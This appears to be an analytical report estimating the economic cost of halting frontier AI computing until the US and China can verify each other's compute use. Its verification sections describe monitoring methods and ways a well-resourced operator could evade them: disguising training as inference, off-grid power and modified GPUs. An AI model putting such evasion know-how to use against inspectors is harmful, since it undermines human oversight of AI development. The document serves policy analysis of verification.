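# The Economic Cost of Pausing Frontier AI Computing While Verification Is Set Up

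## What would a pause-and-verify plan switch off?

A pause-and-verify plan would halt the computing behind the most advanced AI until rival companies and governments can check what each other's machines are doing, then let it resume under those checks. Researchers and policy groups have proposed several versions, usually with the United States and China as the main parties. The versions differ in how much computing they would turn off, and therefore in how much they would cost. Powering down every large AI data center would shut off chatbots and coding assistants, while stopping only the creation of new models would leave those services running.

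A pause-and-verify plan would switch off frontier compute, meaning the AI chips and data centers that companies use to develop or run the most capable AI models. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 is often the unit for counting them. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting frontier AI. This concentration makes a halt much easier to organize. Verification means checks that let one party confirm how another uses compute without relying on the other's word.

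### Training and inference on the same chips

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. A model consists mainly of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. During training, chips run text or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, work out how to adjust each weight to reduce the error, and repeat. Thousands of chips train a single model at once, and they must constantly exchange their adjustments.

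Inference is running a finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer requests from customers or from inside the company. Barnett says a frontier training run uses 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a few GPUs can run the resulting model. But those few GPUs run only one copy, and a company with a very large number of users needs many copies, so inference fills large data centers too.

Training a model and answering customers both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can do either. If the links between its chips are fast enough, an operator can switch a cluster from answering customers to training a new model by loading different software, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) study this kind of hidden repurposing in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They point out that current GPUs expose little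 usage data an outsider could trust, since a resourceful owner can modify the chips or disguise them in software.

Training and inference are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest. A company can use inference to generate training data for a later model. Barnett argues that if models become able to do AI research, they could drive rapid progress in algorithms through inference alone. A plan that stops training but ignores companies' in-house inference might therefore slow development less than its designers expect.

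### Why anyone proposes this

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement noting that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a real risk that progress would then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They write that society may need more time, but that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

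The text had 1,134 signatures that day, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. IFP, a Washington think tank, later put the total at over 1,300.

The statement's signatories asked for the means to slow development but did not ask anyone to pause, so signing it does not imply support for the plans whose costs this report examines. Some have since gone further, though not as far as switching anything off. In a September essay reprinted in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, though he added that progress would "still seem fast." Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, publicly agreed, and OpenAI's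 chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that his company was considering slowing development.

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, the United States and China agree to an explicit, temporary pause in frontier AI research so that, according to Semafor, the industry can build safeguards around further development. The two governments are far from trusting each other on AI. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China was calling the push to pace AI a "Cold War tactic." So any agreement would have to rely on things each side could check for itself.

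### Why "off" is easier to confirm than "inference only"

A working chip draws power and gives off heat, and software can't hide either. By Nvidia's specification, an H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them at full load need about 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly what a small city uses. The simplest check, described in the informal research note *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, is to visit huge data centers and see whether they are using a huge amount of power and cooling. Barnett adds that states could physically disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. These checks don't require anyone to reveal model weights, customer data or source code.

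The check works only for sites that inspectors already know about, so they would need another way to find the rest. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts but that many other large facilities have similar loads, and that an operator who generates electricity off the grid can avoid detection by the utility altogether. Ten megawatts is about what 10,000 H100s would need with cooling, which is the low end of Barnett's range for a frontier training run. Power data alone could therefore miss a secret cluster of that size, though it would be less likely to miss a very large one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, using customer records from chip suppliers to find those outside the giant data centers. That estimate comes from advocates of the plan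 and is untested, but the missing 1.5% would be a problem for every version of a halt, so it gives little reason to prefer one version over another.

Confirming that a running data center does only inference is much harder. The site draws power and gives off heat whether it is doing training or inference, so the inspector has to learn something about the content of the computation, which the owner wants to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell training from inference using power consumption and similar outside measures if the operator is a well-resourced state trying to deceive inspectors.

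They describe a more thorough method, which they call compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and a verifier reruns the work in some of the entries on machines that both sides trust. If the results match, and if the confirmed entries fill enough of the available chip-hours, too little time is left for a secret training run. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a version of this for existing data centers. It uses network taps, which copy the traffic passing between machines, to give inspectors an independent record to compare with the register. A cruder option is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything outside, fast enough for text questions and answers but too slow for the corrections that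 chips exchange during a large training run.

Engineers have built parts of a verification system on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps and recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia chips. A frontier data center can have more than a thousand racks. The paper also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development before use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise found that most plans for a halt depend on measures whose technology is at an early stage of development.

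Other assessments are more optimistic. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, though others would need major investment in new infrastructure. Much of the disagreement seems to be about access. Human auditors who can go anywhere in a building can establish a great deal without new technology, and Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspection can often substitute for technical methods that do not yet exist. The research note on software-based verification gives an extreme example, in which the chips are put in a data center in Greenland and an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together. That would probably work,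 but companies and governments would have to hand over their most valuable hardware. If they will not accept that much intrusion, they need equipment that nobody has yet installed at scale.

Governments that want a halt before the equipment is ready, and that will not take each other's word, can use only the check they can already perform, so they would have to stop first and verify second. Even advocates of a halt do not regard this as the best order. Barnett treats powering down as a last resort for cases where states do not trust the monitoring, because it gives up the economic benefits of inference. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) would rather first build the technical and legal means of stopping, which they call an Off Switch, and use it later for a "Halt". Building first avoids most of the cost of idle machines, but frontier development continues in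 the meantime. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous one thinks those months are.

### Three versions of the halt

In a **full switch-off**, operators power down all frontier compute. Customers lose the leading chatbots, coding agents and every other product that sends requests to the large models. They keep ordinary online services such as email and file storage, without the AI features, and any models they can run on their own equipment, which could include the best openly published ones. Barnett puts the weights of those models at around one terabyte. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and 16 H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. Under a similar limit, an organization with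 half a million dollars of hardware could just about run a top open model for its own staff during the switch-off, but it could not replace a service with millions of users.

In a **training halt**, model development stops, but customers can still use existing models. Plan A, as described in *A short summary of AI 2040*, begins with a worldwide pause on new training runs, probably under inference-only verification, while governments negotiate the terms on which training may resume. The MIRI draft treaty also keeps current AI in use, though it stops only training above a size threshold. On a smaller scale, OpenAI paused training for two weeks in 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. A company can pause on its own authority, but a halt between rivals requires each side to believe that the other's running data centers are not training.

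A **partial cap** limits the compute that companies may use for development, including training runs, experiments and the inference that their own researchers use. The AI Futures Project has proposals for allocating compute along these lines. Customers keep current services and still receive new models, but later than they otherwise would have. The cap is the mildest version for users and probably the most demanding for inspectors, who must establish what kind of work the chips were doing and how much of it was development. Inspectors would need some record of who was using a model and why, because helping a company's engineer design an experiment takes the same sort of computation as helping a customer write a report.

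A single plan could use more than one of these in sequence. It might start with a full switch-off, because rivals can check that immediately, and then restart data centers in groups as each group passes verification, which is called a staged restart. The restarted sites would operate under a training halt or a cap. In that case the most expensive version comes first and lasts until the verification equipment is in place.

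### What a construction ban leaves running

Unlike a ban on new data centers, all three versions restrict the use of existing machines. The best-known American example of such a ban is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. The bill would prohibit building or upgrading AI data centers, including projects already under way, until Congress passes laws that require federal review of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and protect local communities from higher electricity bills and environmental harm. It covers sites used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI use to countries without comparable laws.

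The bill would not turn off any chips. Companies could keep training new models and serving customers with their existing data centers. The quarterly reports it requires would cover energy, water, noise and jobs, but not whether a site does training or inference. Its costs would come from lost growth, whereas a full switch-off would idle equipment that companies have already paid for. The bill could even conflict with a pause-and-verify plan, because it bars "upgrading" an existing AI data center without defining the word, and the ban might also cover adding verification equipment.

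## Which losses count, and how are they added up?

People who agree on every fact about a halt can still reach very different estimates of its cost, because they count different losses. A company's accountants would start from lost sales, while its investors would look at the fall in the share price. Those two figures partly measure the same loss, and neither includes what customers lose when the service stops.

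Social cost-benefit analysis tries to count every gain and loss to anyone in society once, in money where possible. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public projects, gives detailed rules for this, and most of them fit a halt reasonably well. The main exception is the rule to count effects on UK residents, since a halt by the United States and China would affect customers nearly everywhere. An American analyst who counted only American losses would include the profits of American AI companies but leave out the value their foreign customers get from the same services. It makes more sense to count the losses from an international halt worldwide.

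### A $100 service

Suppose a company sells $100 of AI services a month. It spends $30 a month on things it would stop buying if the machines stopped, such as metered electricity. These are its avoidable costs. Its customers pay $100 but would have paid up to $180 rather than go without. (All of these numbers are invented.)

If the service shuts down for a month, the company loses $100 of revenue and saves $30 in costs, so it is $70 worse off. Economists call this $70 its producer surplus, which is revenue minus avoidable costs. The customers keep their $100 but lose something worth $180 to them, so they are $80 worse off. That $80 is their consumer surplus, which is the most they would have paid minus the price. The loss to society is $70 plus $80, or $150.

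Subtracting the $30 of resources used to produce the service from its $180 of value also gives $150. This calculation doesn't use the price. If the company had charged $60 instead of $100 for the same service, its surplus would have been $40 lower and its customers' surplus $40 higher, so the total would still have been $150. Revenue alone can therefore be a poor guide to the loss, since a free chatbot may bring in no revenue and still be worth a good deal to its users.

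The $180 depends on what else customers could use. When one company's chatbot fails for a day, its users can go to a competitor, so they lose little. In a full switch-off, the leading competitors shut down at the same time, and customers have to use smaller models or older software, or do the work themselves. Evidence from ordinary outages would therefore probably understate their losses.

Avoidable costs should reduce the social loss only when the resources involved go to another use or remain available for later. Gas that a power station does not burn can be burned later, so society saves it. But if the company lays off an engineer who then finds no other work, the company saves a salary while society gains nothing in exchange for the lost work.

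### Transfers

HM Treasury defines an economic transfer as money that passes from one party to another without a good or service in return. Taxes, subsidies and fines are typical examples. The payer loses what the recipient gains, so the transfer itself leaves society no richer or poorer.

A halt would probably produce several large transfers. If a government compensated AI companies for the idle months, taxpayers would bear the $70 instead of shareholders, but the total would stay at $150. The $70 already includes the tax the company would have paid on its earnings, so an analyst should not add lost tax revenue on top. Transfers cancel out only when the analyst counts both the payer and the recipient. If the US government compensated a data center owner in another country, the payment would be a loss to Americans but not to the world as a whole.

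The manual allows analysts either to leave transfers out or to enter each one as both a cost and a benefit, but it warns that the second method can push the ratio of benefits to costs artificially towards one. Leaving transfers out is simpler for comparing the cost of a pause with the cost of verification. They still belong in the separate account of who pays that the manual also calls for, and who pays would greatly affect whether anyone agreed to a pause.

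### Two ways to count a loss twice

The easiest mistake is to add the depreciation of idle chips to the surplus those chips would have earned. Suppose the company in the example bought its chips for $2,400 and expects them to last 48 months, so it records $50 of depreciation a month. In a normal month, $50 of its $70 surplus goes towards recovering the price of the chips and $20 is profit. During the halt it loses the whole $70, which already includes the $50. An analyst who adds another $50 for depreciation counts it twice and gets a social loss of $200 instead of $150.

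The purchase price of an AI chip is a sunk cost, because the company has already spent the money and a halt cannot change that. HM Treasury excludes sunk costs but tells analysts to consider the opportunity cost of resources already paid for, which is what they could have earned in their best alternative use. For an idle chip, that is the surplus it would have produced. Depreciation could be a rough substitute if the surplus is unknown, but adding the two would count the same loss twice. Adding a fall in the company's share price would also double count, because the fall is largely investors' estimate of the profits the company will no longer make.

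The other common mistake is to count rent twice when an AI company rents its chips from a cloud company, as many do. Suppose the company in the example pays $60 of its $100 revenue in rent, and the cloud company bears $20 of the $30 in avoidable costs. Adding the two companies' revenues gives a loss of $160, although customers paid only $100. Adding their surpluses avoids this error. The AI company keeps $30 after paying $60 in rent and $10 in other avoidable costs, and the cloud company keeps $40 after paying $20, so the total is the same $70 as before.

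The total does not depend on who bears the loss. If the AI company must keep paying rent under its lease during the halt, it is $90 a month worse off. The cloud company is $20 a month better off, because it collects the rent without running the machines. Together they still lose $70 a month.

### Losses that come back: the 2025 government shutdown

A halt would only delay some of the work it stops. The US government shutdown of October 1 to November 12, 2025 is a useful comparison because a large organization stopped much of its work and then restarted, and government economists estimated how much of the lost output would be recovered.

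The main estimate is the Congressional Budget Office's *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effects of the Government Shutdown* (2025). The office, which does nonpartisan economic analysis for Congress, published it two weeks before the shutdown ended, so it projected the effects for three possible lengths. The shutdown lasted six weeks.

| Length of shutdown | Federal spending delayed | Fall in real GDP, fourth quarter of 2025 | Real GDP never recovered |
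|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | $33 billion | $18 billion | $7 billion |
| Six weeks | $54 billion | $28 billion | $11 billion |
| Eight weeks | $74 billion | $39 billion | $14 billion |

In the six-week case, the office expected the shutdown to lower gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, by $28 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. In the first three quarters of 2026, GDP would be $13 billion, $4 billion and then $1 billion higher than without the shutdown. The permanent loss would be $11 billion, about two fifths of the initial fall (the quarterly figures do not sum exactly because of rounding).

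The office assumed that agencies would eventually make all the purchases of equipment and services they had postponed, half in the quarter when the shutdown ended and half in the next. But the hours that about 650,000 furloughed employees had not worked could not be made up. Congress paid those employees anyway, so total federal pay in the national accounts did not change, and the price of federal labor temporarily rose because the government had paid the same money for less work. An AI company that kept paying its researchers through a halt would be in much the same position.

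The forecast may have been too low. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) estimates that the lost federal labor reduced annualized growth in the fourth quarter by about 1.0 percentage point. In the Congressional Budget Office's four-week case, 1.0 point corresponds to $18 billion. If the same conversion holds, the lost hours alone cost well over $11 billion. The two agencies may value an hour of government work differently, so this is only a rough check.

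Headline figures for the same event were often much larger, and the Congressional Research Service's *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown* (2026) collects several. The White House Council of Economic Advisers projected a loss of about $15 billion a week, or $90 billion over six weeks. Bloomberg put the reduction in activity at about $100 billion but expected most of it to reverse by spring. The consulting firm EY-Parthenon thought around 20% of the lost output would be permanent, including skipped restaurant meals and trips that people would never make up. Anyone quoting a cost for an AI pause should likewise say whether the figure is the loss before or after recovery.

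Chip-hours that go unused during a pause are lost, but some of the work can wait. A law firm that wanted a model to summarize ten thousand old contracts could have it done after the restart. This recovers some of the loss only if there are spare chips to do the work. If data centers are full again as soon as they reopen, the backlog displaces other work.

The office projects a permanent loss of close to $1.8 billion a week, whether the shutdown lasts four weeks or eight. This is weak evidence about a halt of six to eighteen months, because many customers would by then have finished the work some other way or no longer need it. It seems safer to assume that the recoverable share shrinks as the halt gets longer.

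GDP also differs from surplus because it records output at market prices, so it would leave out the $80 of consumer surplus in the $100 example. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service notes that GDP omits the private inconvenience of doing without government services during the shutdown. HM Treasury tells analysts not to compare options by their effect on GDP, partly because most proposals are too small to have a visible effect. A full switch-off might well be large enough. A GDP estimate would then be useful as a second measure of the damage, but adding it to the lost surplus would again count losses twice.

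### Compared with what?

Analysts should measure a halt's losses against what would have happened without it. Comparing the months before and after is easier but can be badly misleading. US growth fell from an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.5% in the fourth, a drop of 3.9 points. The Congressional Budget Office had expected the federal government shutdown to account for only 1.5 points of that drop. Even with the quarter's data, the Bureau of Economic Analysis could isolate only the effect of lost federal labor, because the shutdown's other effects are mixed into its ordinary statistics.

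For AI, a before-and-after comparison would probably err in the other direction, understating the loss. If the $150 monthly surplus would have grown by 5% a month, a twelve-month halt loses about $2,390. An analyst who assumes the surplus would have stayed at $150 would put the loss at $1,800. The longer the halt, the more the estimate depends on a growth forecast that nobody will be able to check.

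The counterfactual also has to include setbacks that would have happened without the halt, such as AI sales lost to a financial slump or a shortage of electricity. If companies would have slowed development on their own, as some of their leaders proposed in September 2026, the halt caused less of the delay.

### Discounting

People generally prefer to have benefits sooner and bear costs later, so economists give less weight to amounts further in the future. To find the present value of an amount that arrives in t years, they divide it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. The rate applies to amounts already adjusted for inflation.

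The choice of discount rate is contentious. The February 2026 edition of the Green Book used 3.5% for the first 30 years. In November, the British government lowered the rate to 3% (University of York, 2026) after an independent review, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). The United States has moved the other way. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the White House budget office withdrew its 2023 guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, in which the higher of the two standard rates is 7%.

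The choice of discount rate makes little difference to the cost of the halt itself. A loss of $1,000 eighteen months away has a present value of $957 at 3% and $903 at 7%, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty about AI revenues. The choice matters a great deal for benefits thirty years away, because $1,000 of those benefits is worth $412 today at 3% and $131 at 7%.

Discounting also gives a simple way to price a delay. If a $1,000 benefit arrives in full but a year late, the delay costs $29 at a 3% discount rate and $65 at 7%. But someone who dies before a new treatment arrives never receives its benefit, and an analyst should count that as a permanent loss.

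Freeman and Groom also recommend a discount rate of 1.5% for projects that protect society against severe, widespread harm, such as pandemic preparedness. Supporters of a pause could argue that it belongs in this group, which would raise the present value of preventing a distant disaster. For the largest projects, they advise against relying too heavily on a standard rate and prefer to analyze directly how people's welfare would change. A long worldwide halt might also be large enough to call for that analysis.

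### The formula

These pieces fit into one sum:

Cost of the pause = (S₁ × f₁) + (S₂ × f₂) + … + (Sₙ × fₙ) + R + D − B

S is the producer and consumer surplus that a full switch-off would destroy in a given month, measured against the counterfactual. In that month, f is the share of compute that is off, and n is the number of months until everything is running again. R is the cost of restarting, including inspections, repairs and rehiring. D is the value lost because better models arrive later than they would have. B is the value people recover afterwards, above what they would have had anyway. All amounts are present values.

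Suppose the compute for the $100 service is completely off for six months, then runs at half capacity for another four. Ignoring growth and discounting, the lost surplus is $150 a month for six months and $75 a month for four, or $1,200 in total. Eight months fully off would lose the same amount, so this pause counts as eight equivalent months. If restarting costs $60, delayed progress costs $200 and customers later recover $110, the total cost of the pause is $1,350.

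The share f should cover only compute that serves customers. Chips that were training a model when the halt began were earning no surplus that month. Their value lies in the later model, which D already includes. In a training halt, f is close to zero and nearly all of the cost is in D. D is also the hardest term to estimate, because it depends on what the delayed models would have been able to do and how quickly researchers could catch up.

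Multiplying by f assumes that every chip is worth the same, which is unlikely. If operators could choose the order of a staged restart, they would bring back the most valuable services first. The first half of the compute would then restore more than half of the surplus, and the formula would overstate the cost. If inspectors instead started with the buildings that are easiest to verify, the formula could understate it.

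## How much revenue would AI companies lose?

A full switch-off would end sales of AI services almost immediately. In late 2026 those sales were probably $9 billion to $25 billion a month worldwide. Most of the uncertainty is about companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI, the two large developers whose AI sales are easiest to separate from the rest of their business.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

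Anthropic's figures are the more reliable because they come from its S-1, the filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company must make before selling shares to the American public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from the version amended on November 2, 2026. Revenue was $16.96 billion from July to September, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. This is booked revenue, meaning it has been recorded for a completed period, though the quarterly accounts are unaudited. Most of it came from customers who pay by the token, the small unit of data that models process, according to *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026). Subscriptions brought in a smaller part.

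Companies also quote an annualized rate, which scales up sales from a recent short period to a full year. It is more current than booked revenue, but it matches a full year's sales only if the recent pace holds. Anthropic's annualized rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, up from roughly $71 billion in late September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*).

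OpenAI is not publicly traded, so its figures come from people who know what it told investors. Its revenue was $10 billion from July to September, up from $6.7 billion in the previous quarter, according to the reports collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The same reports put its annualized revenue at roughly $50 billion at the end of September. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

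Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, gave a much higher figure for late September, close to $70 billion. The two figures probably differ in how sales through partners are counted. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service and keeps part of the price. Dina notes that OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, while Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners in its revenue.

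| Company | Sales | Type of figure | Period | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion | Booked, quarter | July to September 2026 | $5.7 billion |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | Annualized rate | End of October 2026 | $6.8 billion |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | Booked, quarter | July to September 2026 | $3.3 billion |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | Annualized rate | End of November 2026 | $4.2 billion |
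| OpenAI, probably with partners' share | Nearly $70 billion | Annualized rate | Late September 2026 | $5.8 billion |

### One monthly total

The total should cover everything final customers pay, whichever company collects it, including the partners' share of OpenAI's sales. It should leave out the rent AI companies pay for chips, to avoid double counting.

Counting both AI companies' revenue and the rent they pay cloud companies would greatly overstate the total. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. The research firm Sacra calculates that this was 1.72 times Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which puts that spending at about $9.9 billion. Much of that money went to cloud companies. Adding those cloud sales to Anthropic's revenue would give a total near $27 billion, although customers paid only $17 billion.

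The low estimate of total monthly revenue is $9 billion, which is one-third of the $27 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI together booked in the third quarter. It leaves out every other company and all growth since the summer, so actual sales are almost certainly higher.

Other companies are much harder to include. Google, Microsoft and Meta supply much of their AI inside search, office software and advertising. Most of those businesses would survive a switch-off in some form, so the companies' total revenue can't be used to measure the loss. The same is true of Alibaba in China. Other Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, publish their models for anyone to run, so some of the revenue from those models goes to whoever runs them.

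The middle and high values therefore depend on an assumption about how much other companies sell. Both start from the latest annualized rates for Anthropic and OpenAI, including partners' sales, which total $151 billion a year, or $12.6 billion a month. The middle value assumes that all other companies together sell a fifth as much as these two, for a total of about $15 billion a month. The high value assumes they sell as much as these two, for a total of about $25 billion. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts can't be used to determine which is closer, so good figures for Google, Microsoft and the Chinese companies would be better than either assumption. A total using those figures would need to exclude Microsoft's share of OpenAI sales, which the $12.6 billion probably already includes.

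### Which costs would stop

To turn lost revenue into lost producer surplus, an analyst subtracts avoidable costs. A single company's accounts can be a misleading guide to these.

Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. In a halt, it could let these rentals lapse and save billions of dollars, but the owners of the chips would lose the same amount in rent. The only overall saving would be the electricity and upkeep that idle chips no longer need.

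Most of Anthropic's other compute costs would continue. By the end of September it had signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due within a year. Unless a government order released Anthropic from these contracts, it would owe about $5.8 billion a month with almost no sales. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would probably cover the payments for more than a year.

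OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about $21 billion. Switching OpenAI off would save its investors money only if this spending stopped too, and much of it goes on chips and staff that would still be there. A large part also pays for developing future models, and the cost of delaying those belongs in term D of the cost formula.

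Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, is also a poor substitute for producer surplus. It understates the surplus because the direct costs include the price of the chips, which someone has already paid. PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter. On sales of $15 billion a month, that margin would suggest a monthly surplus of only $6.6 billion.

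Electricity is the clearest avoidable cost, and it is small. An H100 needs about one kilowatt with cooling, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs 10 cents an hour. If the chip rents for $2.50 an hour (an assumed price), electricity is 4% of the rent. At 4% of Anthropic's whole third-quarter compute bill, electricity would cost about $0.4 billion, or a little over 2% of revenue. It would be a larger share of revenue at a company that uses more compute for each dollar of sales, as OpenAI probably does.

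Payment fees, repairs and some outside contractors would add a few more percentage points. A reasonable middle assumption for avoidable costs is 10% of revenue, with a range of 5% to 20%. At 10%, sales of $15 billion a month would yield a producer surplus of about $13.5 billion. The avoidable share would probably rise in a long halt, as engineers and sales staff moved to other companies and did useful work there.

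### Why growth matters so much

If sales are growing, each month of a halt costs more than the one before. Let R be monthly revenue when the halt begins and g the continuous monthly growth rate. Without the halt, revenue after t months would have been running at R × e^(gt) a month. Adding this up over a halt of T months gives

Revenue lost = R × (e^(gT) − 1) / g

The growth rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth multiple, divided by 12. If sales triple every year, g is ln(3)/12, or about 0.092. As g approaches zero, the formula reduces to R × T.

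If sales start at $10 billion a month and triple every year, a halt would cost AI companies about $80 billion in revenue over 6 months, $218 billion over 12 and $458 billion over 18. With no growth, the losses would be $60 billion, $120 billion and $180 billion. Growth therefore makes the loss a third larger for a 6-month halt and about two and a half times as large for an 18-month halt.

The formula also assumes that the growth rate stays constant, which is rare when growth is fast. If the growth rate started at the same level but fell steadily to zero over the 18 months, the loss would be about $320 billion instead of $458 billion.

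The starting date matters for the same reason. If sales triple in a year, a halt that begins a year later starts from three times the monthly revenue, so the estimated revenue loss for a halt of the same length also triples.

### Could the growth last?

Tripling every year would be slower than the growth seen in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI together booked about $18.3 billion in revenue in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third, a rise of 48%. Four quarters of growth at that rate would multiply quarterly revenue by nearly five.

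More recent figures are weaker. OpenAI's annualized revenue did not grow in October or November, and EconoTimes reports that its performance was nearly 20% below its projections for the quarter. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, links the stall to a poorly received model. Anthropic kept growing, by about 14% between late September and the end of October. Together the two companies grew by about 8% over that period, from an annualized $121 billion to $131 billion. If that growth took one month, the same pace would multiply their sales by about 2.6 in a year. A single month is weak evidence, especially when the two companies were growing at such different rates.

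Anthropic's compute spending also grew faster than its revenue between the two quarters. Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute spending was 2.08 in the second quarter, which implies that compute spending rose 77%, from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47%. This was partly due to the high price of short-term compute, which Anthropic expects to replace with cheaper long-term capacity. According to MarketWatch, however, revenue rose 1,127% over a full year, while compute spending rose 382%.

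Price competition also slows revenue growth. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Price cuts reduce the revenue companies would lose in a halt but don't make the service less useful, so revenue can grow more slowly than the value users would lose.

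Anthropic's contracts indicate roughly how much growth it is preparing for. After the first year's $69.8 billion, it owes about $378 billion more by the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year. At the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute spending, that much compute would support annual sales of around $200 billion, two and a half times the October rate. Anthropic could also rent more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the stated total. Williams (2026) likewise concludes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending.

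Investors seem to have expected something similar. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion, set in May 2026, required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Reaching that from the October rate would take average growth of roughly 50% to 60% a year. Growth would normally be faster than average in the early years, and the valuation has since risen, so revenue that doubled over the next year would fit this path, while revenue that tripled would be well ahead of it. Anthropic warned in its filing, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates."

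The size of the market also limits revenue growth. If sales of $25 billion a month tripled every year, they would reach $130 billion a month after 18 months, or about $1.6 trillion a year. That equals around 5% of annual US output, although the customers would be all over the world. Sales could grow that much if AI took over a large share of paid office work, but companies would have to reorganize their work and budgets very quickly.

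These considerations suggest three cases. The low case has sales of $9 billion a month, no growth and avoidable costs of 20%. The middle case has sales of $15 billion a month, doubling every year, and avoidable costs of 10%. The high case has sales of $25 billion a month, tripling every year, and avoidable costs of 5%. The table shows amounts in billions of dollars, before discounting, and assumes a full switch-off that ends all at once.

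| Loss over the halt | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 6 months | 54 | 108 | 200 |
| Revenue, 12 months | 108 | 260 | 546 |
| Revenue, 18 months | 162 | 475 | 1,146 |
| Producer surplus, 6 months | 43 | 97 | 190 |
| Producer surplus, 12 months | 86 | 234 | 519 |
| Producer surplus, 18 months | 130 | 427 | 1,089 |

The high estimate of lost revenue is a little under four times the low one for a six-month halt, and seven times the low one for an eighteen-month halt. Growth accounts for most of the wider gap. The high eighteen-month estimate combines the most generous assumption about other companies with growth that would have to continue well past any recent forecast, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a likely outcome.

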